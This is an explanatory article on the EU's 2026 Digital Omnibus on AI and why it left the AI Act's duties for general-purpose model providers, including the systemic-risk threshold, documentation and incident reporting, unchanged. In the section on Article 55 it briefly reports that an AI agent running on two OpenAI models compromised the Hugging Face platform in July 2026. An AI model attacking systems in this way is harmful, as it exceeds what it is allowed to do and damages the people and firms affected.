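# General-purpose AI model rules in the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI

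## The AI Act's two sets of rules and the law that amended them

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (in its original form, the 2024 Act), is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were due to begin in later years. The EU first amended it in July 2026, through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, whose short name is the Digital Omnibus on AI. In EU usage, an "omnibus" is a single law that changes many existing provisions at once. The amendment postponed the duties for AI products in sensitive uses, such as recruitment software, and put more products under the European Commission's supervision. It made few changes to the rules for the large models that many of those products run on.

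### Systems by use, models by capability

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. An AI system is a product people use, such as a chatbot, and the legal duties attached to it depend on its purpose. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many products, and the duties attached to it depend on its capabilities.

Suppose a company trains a large language model and builds a chatbot on it. The model is the trained network, which the company may also license to other firms. The chatbot is that network plus an interface, instructions and filters. Under the Act, the company is the provider of both, because it develops them and puts them on the market under its own name. A bank that gives the chatbot to its staff is a deployer, because it uses the chatbot under its own authority.

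The rules for the chatbot depend on how it is used. On its web page *AI Act*, the European Commission sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring. The next covers high-risk uses, which can seriously harm health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission's examples include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates loan applicants. The other two levels are limited and minimal risk. A chatbot that answers everyday questions is low on this scale, and its provider mainly has transparency duties, such as marking generated text and images as artificial. If the company sells a version of the same chatbot to employers for ranking job applicants, that version will normally be a high-risk AI system, even if the code hardly changes. The provider then has to meet the requirements in Chapter III of the Act, including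 those on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness. A system can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product such as a medical device.

Chapter V of the Act (Articles 51 to 56) gives the company the same duties for its model whether the model ends up suggesting recipes or ranking job applicants. Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties, such as documentation. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act calls "models with systemic risk", have further ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps a computer performs.

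The two sets of rules also started to apply at different times. The duties on model providers and the bans in the 2024 Act already applied when the European Commission published its proposal to amend the Act, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), in November 2025. Most other provisions, above all those on high-risk systems, were due to apply on 2 August 2026 or 2 August 2027.

Supervision also differs. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and, since the amendment, certain AI systems. Market surveillance authorities, usually national bodies, check whether the other systems on the market comply with the Act. In the recitals of the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council of the EU (*Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) note that the Commission alone is competent for models, and separately set out which systems should also come under the AI Office. The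 company's own chatbot is one of these systems because the same provider made the model and the product. A chatbot that an unrelated firm builds on the licensed model generally remains under a national authority.

The EU delayed the AI Act's rules for the CV-ranking product, giving the company well over a year more to comply, but it did not delay the rules for the model the product is built on. A model developer who relied on reports that the EU had "delayed the AI Act" would already be in breach.

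### The Digital Omnibus package

Three institutions make EU law of this kind. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal. The European Parliament, elected by EU citizens, and the Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, must then adopt the same text. Each first settles its own position, and then their negotiators meet with the Commission in talks known as trilogues to work out a compromise.

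On 19 November 2025 the Commission published a Digital Omnibus package with proposals for two regulations, one amending the AI Act and the other dealing with data and cybersecurity law. *Council of the EU agrees position on EU AI Act streamlining proposal* (Stevens & Bolton, 2026) lists the General Data Protection Regulation, the ePrivacy Directive, the Data Act and the NIS2 cybersecurity directive among the laws covered by the second proposal. According to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the legislators separated the AI proposal and passed it quickly so that the new deadlines would take effect before the old ones expired on 2 August 2026. The data and cybersecurity proposal was still under negotiation when the AI proposal became law.

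The European Commission justified the AI proposal by pointing to delays in preparing for the 2024 Act. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems and relies on harmonised standards, written by the European standardisation organisations, to supply the technical detail. A provider that follows these standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The standards were late, and many member states had yet to designate the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would test certain products before sale. Providers facing the August 2026 deadline would therefore have had to guess what compliance required, in some cases with no authority to consult. The Commission warned that such delays could raise compliance costs considerably and slow innovation.

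The Commission based this assessment on several rounds of consultation. Three public consultations in the spring and summer of 2025, formally on other subjects, included questions about simplifying the digital rules and received 718 responses. A call for evidence on the package itself received 513 more between mid-September and mid-October, and 106 small and medium-sized enterprises answered a separate panel. According to the Commission, respondents broadly agreed that some of the digital rules needed to be simpler to apply, but disagreed about some of the more tailored measures.

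Both of the stated causes concern the Act's rules on AI systems. The delay in setting up national authorities does not hinder the supervision of models, because the Commission supervises them itself. Model providers were also not waiting for the high-risk standards. They had a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which they can use to show that they meet their duties, and the Commission counted it among the tools that had already made the rules clearer. These causes therefore gave no reason to postpone or loosen the duties on models, and the proposal did not amend Articles 51 to 55. Its only change to Chapter V concerned the Commission's own power over codes of practice.

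The Commission estimated that businesses, administrations and the public could save roughly EUR 297.2 to 433.2 million. It called these estimates initial and did not state how many years they covered, so they indicate little more than an order of magnitude. It also expected easier compliance and enforcement to bring benefits that it could not quantify.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, the study in which it compares policy options and their effects before proposing a law. It said that the amendments were "technical in nature", since they served to carry out rules the legislators had already agreed on and left no options that could usefully be compared. It instead set out its reasoning and the expected savings in a staff working document.

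That description suits parts of the proposal, such as a single application procedure for testing bodies and simpler paperwork for small mid-caps (companies that have outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but are not yet large). It is harder to accept for the delay, which could make people screened by recruitment software wait up to sixteen months beyond August 2026 for the Act's protection. That is a substantive change, and an assessment could have compared shorter and longer delays. The transfer of supervision to the AI Office was also substantial, since the Commission estimated that the office's new tasks would take 53 full-time staff, only 15 of whom it could find by redeployment. The Commission argued that the amendments changed neither the range of systems regulated nor the substantive requirements on them. That accurately describes what providers would eventually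 have to do, but it leaves out the people affected in the meantime. The word "technical" is much more accurate for the changes affecting general-purpose models.

### From proposal to law

The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, a little over eight months after the proposal of 19 November 2025. The EU's data protection authorities delivered a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026. The Council of the EU, in *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026), also records opinions from the European Central Bank on 13 March, the European Economic and Social Committee on 18 March and the Committee of the Regions on 7 May.

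The Council was ready first, on 13 March 2026, when the member states' ambassadors to the EU agreed its negotiating mandate. According to Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act*, the text "puts the brakes on the Commission's ambitions". It also included a ban on sexual deepfakes, which the Commission had not proposed, and the governments had largely agreed on this version, according to MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026).

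Parliament's internal market and civil liberties committees adopted a joint position on 18 March (Inside Privacy, *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The full Parliament endorsed it on 26 March (European Parliament, 2026) by 569 votes to 45, and negotiators planned their first three-way political meeting for the same day (MLex, *EU lawmakers endorse position on AI Act changes, initiate negotiations*, 2026).

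Observers expected a deal in late April, but it was delayed because the two sides could not agree on Annex I, the Act's list of product-safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The dispute was about AI inside physical goods, and it changed the title of the final law. The proposal would have amended two regulations, the AI Act and the one on civil aviation. The adopted text also amends the machinery regulation and moves most AI requirements for machines into that sector's own rules.

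The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Votes in favour had fallen by 146 since March, while votes against had barely grown. The agreed text included a ban on "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Agence Europe connects the ban with the scandal over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. With the ban, the law contained more than the technical adjustments the Commission had described in its draft.

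Parliament had voted for the text already agreed with the Council, so no second reading was necessary. The Council adopted the law on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 24 July and entered into force three days later, six days before the original high-risk deadline of 2 August.

The amending regulation makes 43 numbered changes to the AI Act. Only one, to Article 56(6), is in the chapter on general-purpose models.

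| Subject | Place in the AI Act | Changed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification of models with systemic risk | Articles 51 and 52 | No |
| Duties on all providers of general-purpose models | Articles 53 and 54 | No |
| Extra duties for models with systemic risk | Article 55 | No |
| Assessment of the code of practice for models | Article 56(6) | Yes |
| Commission's powers over model providers, including fines | Articles 88 to 94 and 101 | No |
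| AI Office's supervision of AI systems | Articles 75 to 75d | Yes |
| Start dates for high-risk AI systems | Article 113 | Yes |
| Time to begin marking generated content, for systems already on the market | Article 111(4) | Yes |
| Prohibited practices | Article 5 | Yes |
| AI literacy of staff | Article 4 | Yes |
| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias | Article 4a | Yes |

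## The duties on model providers that stayed the same

The Digital Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the duties on model providers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's copy of the Act with the 2026 changes marked, shows no edits to these articles.

### Which models pose systemic risk

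Under Article 51, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Benchmarks and other tests can establish that a model has them, but the results are open to dispute. A developer can calculate the number of operations used in training, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has these capabilities if that number is above 10^25.

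Engineers usually estimate the number of operations used to train a large language model by multiplying together six, the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the network) and the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold.

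Compute is an imperfect guide to capability. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations falls under the presumption even if it is well behind the leading models, while a model that matches them with less compute may not. The Act therefore lets providers contest the classification and lets the Commission designate models that the presumption misses.

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. The panel, a group of 60 independent experts, held its first meeting before enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. To designate a model, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities, based on the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's number of parameters, data, training compute,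 benchmark results, autonomy and access to tools.

The annex's criteria also include how many people and firms use the model. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The provider of a model trained with far less than 10^25 operations could therefore face the systemic-risk duties partly because so many firms use it.

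### Notification and the right to contest

Article 52 requires a provider whose model has high-impact capabilities to notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets that condition or it becomes known that it will. Developers reserve chips for a large training run well in advance and normally know roughly how much compute it will take, so the deadline can pass long before the model is finished.

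The provider can use the notification to argue that its model should not count as one with systemic risk. It must show that the model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk even though it meets the condition. The Commission must reject arguments that the provider has not sufficiently substantiated. Article 52 does not suspend the provider's duties while the Commission considers its arguments.

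If the Commission has designated a model under Annex XIII, the provider can ask for a reassessment six months after the decision. The request must give objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if the provider failed to notify it. It must publish an up-to-date list of all models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

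### What every provider owes

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, whatever their training compute. Providers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, including the training process, the data, the compute used and the energy consumed. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe their evaluations and any adversarial testing.

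Model providers must give a separate set of information to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. Annex XII lists the minimum contents. The information must give these companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. They have their own duties under the Act. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, would struggle to document its product without knowing the model's limits.

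The article also requires a provider to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider must identify and respect reservations of rights, which rightholders can use under the EU's 2019 copyright directive to keep their works out of text and data mining. It must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of its training content, using a template from the AI Office, whereas the authorities must keep the technical documentation confidential.

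Providers of open-source models are exempt from both documentation duties. To qualify, a provider must use a licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute the model, and must publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. An open licence does not automatically free a developer from the rules, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. This makes sense because published parameters help other firms study a model but do not show whose work the provider trained it on. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

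Under Article 54, providers established outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU, by written mandate, before placing a model on the EU market. The representative must verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and fulfilled its duties under Article 53 and, where it applies, Article 55. It must also keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release and cooperate with the AI Office, which can contact it instead of the provider.

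A representative that has reason to believe the provider is breaching the Act must end the mandate and immediately explain why to the AI Office, which supervises the provider. Open-source providers do not need a representative unless their model has systemic risk.

### The extra duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55 adds four duties:

- **Evaluation.** The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the provider must document it.
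- **Risk assessment and mitigation.** The provider must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use. According to The Brussels Times, these include humans losing control of a model, cyberattacks, manipulation of people, violations of fundamental rights, and incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.
- **Incident reporting.** The provider must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, it must also inform national authorities.
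- **Cybersecurity.** The provider must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure.

The article is short and leaves much to interpretation. In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models compromised Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes this as an example of the systemic risk the Act was designed to address.

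It is less clear whether a provider would have to report such an event as a serious incident. The Act's definition covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

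A provider might have to report a break-in at a software company under Article 55 if it exposed personal data or if the damage counted as serious harm to property. Otherwise, the provider could argue that it had nothing to report.

It is also unclear how far the duties apply before release. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model is on the market. Yet Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, and the notification deadline can pass during training. The Act could be read narrowly, so that a provider has no duties for a model it is still testing internally, or more broadly, so that a provider that intends to release a model has duties during its training. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, seems to prefer the broader reading, since Arab48 reports her as saying that the rules cover the life cycle of models.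 The amending regulation did not change Article 2(8), so it did not settle the question.

### Comparing the texts

The European Union's amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), does not change Articles 51 to 55 of the Act. Its amendments follow the order of the Act's articles, and they go from Article 50 (point 20) directly to Article 56 (point 21) and then Article 57 (point 22).

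The regulation also leaves the related provisions on model providers unchanged. Point 34 amends Article 77 and point 35 amends Article 95, so Articles 88 to 94, on the Commission's powers over model providers, stay the same. Points 38 and 39 amend Articles 99 and 111, so Article 101, which covers fines on model providers, is also unchanged. Within Article 111, the regulation replaces paragraph 2, on high-risk systems, and adds paragraph 4, on marking generated content, but it does not change paragraph 3, which gives older models more time. The regulation amends Annexes I and VIII and adds Annex XIV, but it does not amend Annexes XI to XIII.

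The Commission did not propose any changes to model providers' duties. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) explains its amendments paragraph by paragraph, and the explanation goes from Article 50 to Article 56 and then to Article 57. It also skips Articles 88 to 94 and Article 101. The proposal's changes to Article 111 concerned high-risk systems and the marking of generated content.

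The unchanged Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still mention an "approved" code of practice, although the new Article 56(6) no longer gives the Commission the power to approve one. The recital that explains this change cites Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives, apparently by mistake for Article 55(2).

### When the duties apply

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025. Article 113, point (b), sets that date, and the amending regulation changed only the points around it. The Commission could not enforce the duties for the first year. Its powers to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines began on 2 August 2026, according to Soares and to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

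In late August the Commission sent requests for information about safety and security measures to companies, some of them Chinese, and by October it was reviewing more than 30 replies, according to Arab48. The Commission did not name the companies, and such a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The Act defines "placing on the market" as making a model available in the EU for the first time, whether for payment or free of charge. A company can therefore have duties now for a newer model and another year to comply for an older one.

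### A worked example

Suppose a Canadian developer trains the model from the calculation above, which has 500 billion parameters and takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train. Training starts on 1 May 2026 and runs at a steady rate for 90 days, until 29 July. The developer releases the model in the EU on 15 October 2026.

The run reaches 10^25 operations after a third of that time, at the end of 30 May. The developer must notify within two weeks, by 13 June. In practice, it should notify earlier, because it planned the whole run in advance and knew the model would cross the threshold.

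| What the developer owes | Article | Due under the 2024 Act | Due under the amended Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification to the Commission | 52 | Two weeks after knowing that the model will pass 10^25; 13 June 2026 at the latest | Same |
| Technical documentation | 53 | By release on 15 October 2026, then kept up to date | Same |
| Information for companies building on the model | 53 | By release, then kept up to date | Same |
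| Copyright policy | 53 | By release | Same |
| Public summary of training content | 53 | By release | Same |
| Authorised representative in the EU | 54 | Before release | Same |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | 55 | From release at the latest | Same |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | 55 | From release at the latest | Same |
| Reports of serious incidents | 55 | Without undue delay after an incident | Same |
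| Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure | 55 | From release at the latest | Same |

Three of the Article 55 duties are marked "at the latest" in the table because of the uncertainty about development before release, which is the same in both versions of the Act. Under both versions, the Commission can enforce the duties from the day of release, because its powers began on 2 August 2026. The developer did not have to change its plans when the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, two days before training ended.

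An open licence would not shorten the list, because the model has systemic risk. If the developer had used only 3 × 10^24 operations and the Commission had not designated the model, an open-source release would reduce the developer's duties to the copyright policy, the training summary and general cooperation with the authorities. If the developer had released the original model in June 2025, it would have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

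### What the Commission can still change

The Commission can still change some of these rules without a new law. Under Article 51(3), it can amend the 10^25 threshold and add benchmarks and indicators by delegated act. A delegated act changes or supplements non-essential parts of a law, and Parliament or the Council can object to it. The Commission can also use delegated acts to update the criteria in Annex XIII and the documentation requirements in Annexes XI and XII, and to set methods for measuring compute and energy use. It cannot use them to repeal the four duties in Article 55.

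The amending regulation preserved these powers. It amended Article 97, which governs delegated acts, to add two new powers, and kept the Commission's power to change the threshold. According to the EU's text, that power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also revoke it at any time. A delegated act takes effect if neither objects within three months of notification, and either can extend that period by another three months. The threshold could therefore change within a few months of a Commission decision, whereas the omnibus took eight months even on an urgent timetable.

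Article 51(3) lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons to change the threshold, but they support opposite changes. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because 10^25 operations become cheaper and more developers cross the threshold with models that are far from the most advanced. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute, so some very capable models may stay below the threshold unless it is lowered.

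If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the presumption would no longer cover the Canadian developer's model. The developer would still have its duties under Articles 53 and 54, but it would have those under Article 55 only if tests showed that the model had high-impact capabilities or the Commission designated it.

The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold by late October 2026. It was still 10^25 in Osborne Clarke's text of 30 July, and Arab48's 11 October account of the rules mentions no change. An act notified after July could have taken effect by late October only if Parliament and the Council had both cleared it early.

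The Commission has, however, issued guidelines on who has these duties. Its guidelines of July 2025 generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They also address companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider itself if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the Canadian developer's model, a third is 10^25 operations, far more than a customer would normally use to adapt a model to its own needs. (Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* dates guidelines on this subject to 18 July 2026, but this is probably a slip for 2025.)

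Neither of these figures is in the Act, and the Commission can revise its guidelines without asking Parliament or the Council. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but only the Commission enforces the model rules, so developers have good reason to follow its interpretation. The Commission may also issue guidance on the exclusion for research and development, since it promised in its proposal to explain how the exclusion works in practice, with priority for medicines and medical devices.

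The European Commission also publishes studies with more detailed interpretations. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (28 October 2026) examines a commitment in the voluntary code that requires providers to assign responsibility within the company for systemic risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It includes a detailed checklist for doing so. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how to divide that work internally. The study may help them divide it, but it does not add to their legal duties.

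## How Council and Parliament treated the systemic-risk duties

The Commission did not propose changes to Articles 51 to 55, but the Council and Parliament could have amended them, just as they added the deepfake ban and changed the rules for machinery.

Any member of Parliament can table an amendment in committee, but it has no effect unless Parliament adopts it and the Council then accepts it. In the Council, the government holding the rotating presidency writes compromise texts for the other governments to comment on. Cyprus held the presidency in the first half of 2026, and its drafts were not binding until the governments agreed on a negotiating mandate.

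### The Council's drafts

The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2026), the first of three drafts, dates from 22 January, and government representatives discussed it on 30 January. The governments responded with 226 pages of comments and amendments. According to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*, these showed that the governments increasingly wanted to regain control over some of the most sensitive points.

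The Council of the European Union's *Second Presidency compromise text* (2026) followed on 12 February. The Council of the European Union's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026) came on 5 March, after 21 governments had commented on the second. Neither draft amends Articles 51 to 55. The only change either makes to Chapter V is to Article 56(6), on the code of practice.

The first draft probably did not amend Articles 51 to 55 either. In the second draft, the Presidency marked what it had added and deleted since the first, and none of those changes involves an amendment to these articles.

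The governments agreed their mandate on 13 March, eight days after the third draft. The mandate included a ban on sexual deepfakes that was not in the third draft, so late additions were still possible. However, neither the second nor the third draft changed the model duties, and no such change reached the final law.

At least one government was wary of additions that might take time. In comments on the second draft, compiled by the Council of the European Union (2026), it agreed that the issue behind one proposed addition required action, but wrote that this "should not justify delaying the planned progress of the Digital Omnibus". It was also waiting for the Council's legal service to analyse whether the addition could be included. The comment was probably about the deepfake ban, so it does not show how governments viewed the model duties.

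Between the second and third drafts, the Presidency added two passages about models to the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. In recital 14, the Council noted that the Commission already had exclusive competence for general-purpose models under Article 88. The Presidency used this as a reason to refine the AI Office's competence over systems built on those models, but did not suggest changing the supervision of the models themselves.

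The other passage, in recital 23, concerns codes of practice. It includes an apparently mistaken reference to Article 54(2), which is still in the adopted law. The reference is not in the second draft, so it was added between 12 February and 5 March.

### Changes close to the model rules

The Presidency's drafts changed several provisions that are easy to confuse with the rules on models. They could also have changed those rules without amending Articles 51 to 55, for example by redefining a term or moving a date.

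**Classification.** The Council of the European Union amended Article 3 in the third draft but kept its definitions of "systemic risk" and "high-impact capabilities", which help determine which models Article 55 covers. The amendments added definitions of small and medium-sized enterprises and small mid-caps and revised the definition of real-world testing. The Council also left Annex XIII, which contains the criteria for designating models, unchanged.

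Both drafts amend Article 69, which lets national governments consult the scientific panel. The amendment would simplify the fees and let governments approach the experts without going through the Commission. It would not affect the panel's power to alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risk.

The drafts also include a new Annex XIV, which lists codes for AI technologies. The codes are used to describe which AI systems a testing body is qualified to assess. One group covers systems based on general-purpose models, and the second draft includes a separate code for "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The codes do not show whether a model has systemic risk.

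Both drafts change serious-incident reporting only for high-risk AI systems. Providers of these systems normally report incidents to national market surveillance authorities, but under the drafts they would report to the AI Office if it supervised their system. Model providers already report incidents to the AI Office under Article 55, and the drafts leave that duty unchanged.

The Presidency also left it unclear how far Article 55 applies before release and which incidents providers must report. The third draft amends two paragraphs of Article 2, which sets the Act's scope, but leaves the exclusion for research and development and the definition of a serious incident unchanged.

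The duties on model providers began before the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026, under an exception. The exception does not cover the Commission's powers over these providers or the fines on them, so both depended on the general date.

If the legislators had moved the Act's general application date, the model duties would have stayed in force, but the Commission would have had to wait longer to enforce them. In both drafts, the Council postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the high-risk rules. It kept the general date, so the start date of the Commission's powers over model providers did not change.

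The drafts' long new passages on fines and daily penalty payments apply to AI systems under the AI Office's supervision. They build on Article 99, the general article on penalties, whereas Article 101 covers fines on model providers.

The Presidency's version of Article 99 would extend the lower ceiling on fines for products to small mid-caps, but the Presidency did not create a lower ceiling for models. For example, a small mid-cap with an annual turnover of EUR 100 million might develop both a model and a product. Articles 99 and 101 both refer to EUR 15 million and 3% of worldwide turnover, which for this company is EUR 3 million. Under the Presidency's version of Article 99, the lower figure would be the maximum, so the company would risk a fine of up to EUR 3 million for most breaches involving its product. Under Article 101, the higher figure is the maximum, so it could still be fined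 up to EUR 15 million for its model.

### Parliament's amendments

Two committees led the work in Parliament, each with its own rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's position. The rapporteurs were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right EPP group, for the internal market committee, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the liberal Renew group, for the civil liberties committee.

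The two rapporteurs' draft report, the European Parliament's *Ontwerpverslag over het voorstel voor een verordening* (2026), is dated 5 February. It made only minor amendments to the Commission's text, according to Agence Europe's *Revision of AI Act*. Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act* reports that it contained only what the rapporteurs had agreed on. Other members were expected to add more.

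Members tabled 426 amendments, numbered 25 to 450 and published in three volumes that follow the order of the law. The third volume opens with amendments to Article 75, so any to Articles 51 to 55 would most likely be in the second, the European Parliament's *Amendementen 171* (2026). If members did table changes to the model duties, none are in the final law.

In Amendment 318, Virginie Joron, Ernő Schaller-Baross and five other members of the European Parliament proposed deleting the Commission's new version of Article 75(1). This would have kept the 2024 rules on the AI Office's supervision of AI systems. It would not have affected the duties on models, which Article 75(1) does not govern. Parliament and the Council later changed Article 75(1) despite the objection.

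Other committees could also propose amendments through non-binding opinions to the lead committees. Sergey Lagodinsky wrote the legal affairs committee's opinion of 25 February, *Advies van de Commissie juridische zaken* (European Parliament, 2026). Emma Rafowicz drafted the culture committee's opinion. In the version the European Parliament published, its first amendment would have added a recital on the effective implementation of the Act, which could guide interpretation but could not impose a duty on a model provider.

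On 18 March the lead committees adopted their report by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists changes to registration, documentation for medium-sized companies, AI built into regulated products, the marking of generated content and AI literacy. All these changes concern AI systems or the people who work with them.

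One account, PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026), says the committee's report required providers and deployers of models with systemic risk to document incidents in a "consistent manner". Article 55 already required providers to document serious incidents. The reported change could have made their records easier to compare, but it would not have changed which incidents they had to record.

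This account may be wrong, because the reported wording fits Article 55 poorly: the article imposes no duties on deployers. Even if the committees adopted the wording, it is not in the final law. PPC Land also reports that the 10^25 threshold stayed in place.

The full Parliament endorsed its position on 26 March, with 23 members abstaining, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. In the talks that followed, negotiators could use a table to compare the European Commission's proposal, Parliament's and the Council's mandates, and the draft agreement side by side.

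Council and Parliament reached a deal in the early hours of 7 May that did not postpone the duties on models with systemic risk. Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light* reports that the lead committees approved it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions. The article describes the aim as postponing obligations for "high-risk AI systems and models", which is misleading because the Act has no category of high-risk models.

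Parliament's summary is also easy to misread. It describes a streamlined implementation of "certain rules relating to general-purpose AI systems" within the AI Office, which refers to the supervision of products built on general-purpose models. The negotiators did ask the Commission to give the AI Office adequate staff, money and technical resources, which could indirectly help enforce Article 55, since the same office supervises models.

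| Text | Classification of models | Article 55 | Model timetable | Fines on model providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Presidency draft, 22 January 2026 | Probably unchanged | Probably unchanged | Probably unchanged | Probably unchanged |
| Second Presidency draft, 12 February | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Third Presidency draft, 5 March | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
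| Council mandate, 13 March | Probably unchanged | Probably unchanged | Probably unchanged | Probably unchanged |
| Parliament's committee report, 18 March | Threshold unchanged, according to PPC Land | Change to incident records, according to PPC Land | Agence Europe reports delays for high-risk systems | European Parliamentary Research Service reports minor changes for medium-sized companies |
| Deal of 7 May, as adopted | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

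### The case for changing the duties

Industry had asked for several of the changes in the proposal. The German AI association KIBV (2026) named four that matched its own positions:

- no registration for systems that providers consider not to be high-risk
- a lighter approach to AI literacy
- more regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI under supervision
- a start date for the high-risk rules that depended on whether supporting measures were ready

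None of these proposals is about the duties on models. In its third draft, the Council rejected two of them by restoring registration in a simpler form and replacing the conditional start with fixed dates.

The conservative ECR group, which wanted the law to do more for business, voted for the committees' position but warned that it fell short of what Europe needed to compete in AI, according to ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*. The group was arguing for lighter regulation in general and did not specify which duties it would have relaxed.

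A model developer seeking a pause could have used the Commission's argument about missing standards. Model providers had a code of practice, but the Council wrote in its third draft that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of conformity. A provider that follows the code therefore cannot be sure the Commission will find it compliant.

The comparison has limits, since model providers already had both a code of practice and a supervisor. Postponing the high-risk rules gave companies more time to prepare for duties that had not begun, whereas pausing the model rules would have suspended duties that companies were already supposed to be meeting. That would have benefited the companies that had done the least to comply.

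There was also a case for making the duties clearer or stricter. The legislators could have stated in Article 55 which duties apply during training, or written a definition of serious incidents better suited to models. Amending the Act would have given providers more certainty than guidelines can, and would have given the Commission a stronger basis for enforcement.

However, reopening the articles could have upset earlier compromises. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) saw a risk that simplification would disturb the "fragile equilibrium" reached in the original negotiations. Time was also short, and after the dispute over product-safety laws, another over models could have delayed the deal further. This is a good argument against a broad revision but a weaker one against a small clarification, since the legislators found time to add a new ban.

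The participants mostly explained their changes rather than the provisions they left alone. In the recitals of the second and third Presidency drafts, the Council of the European Union gave no specific reason for keeping the model duties as they were. It came closest in Recital 2, where it wrote that experience with the parts of the Act already in application, which include the model duties, could inform those still to come. The rest of that recital is mainly about problems with the high-risk rules.

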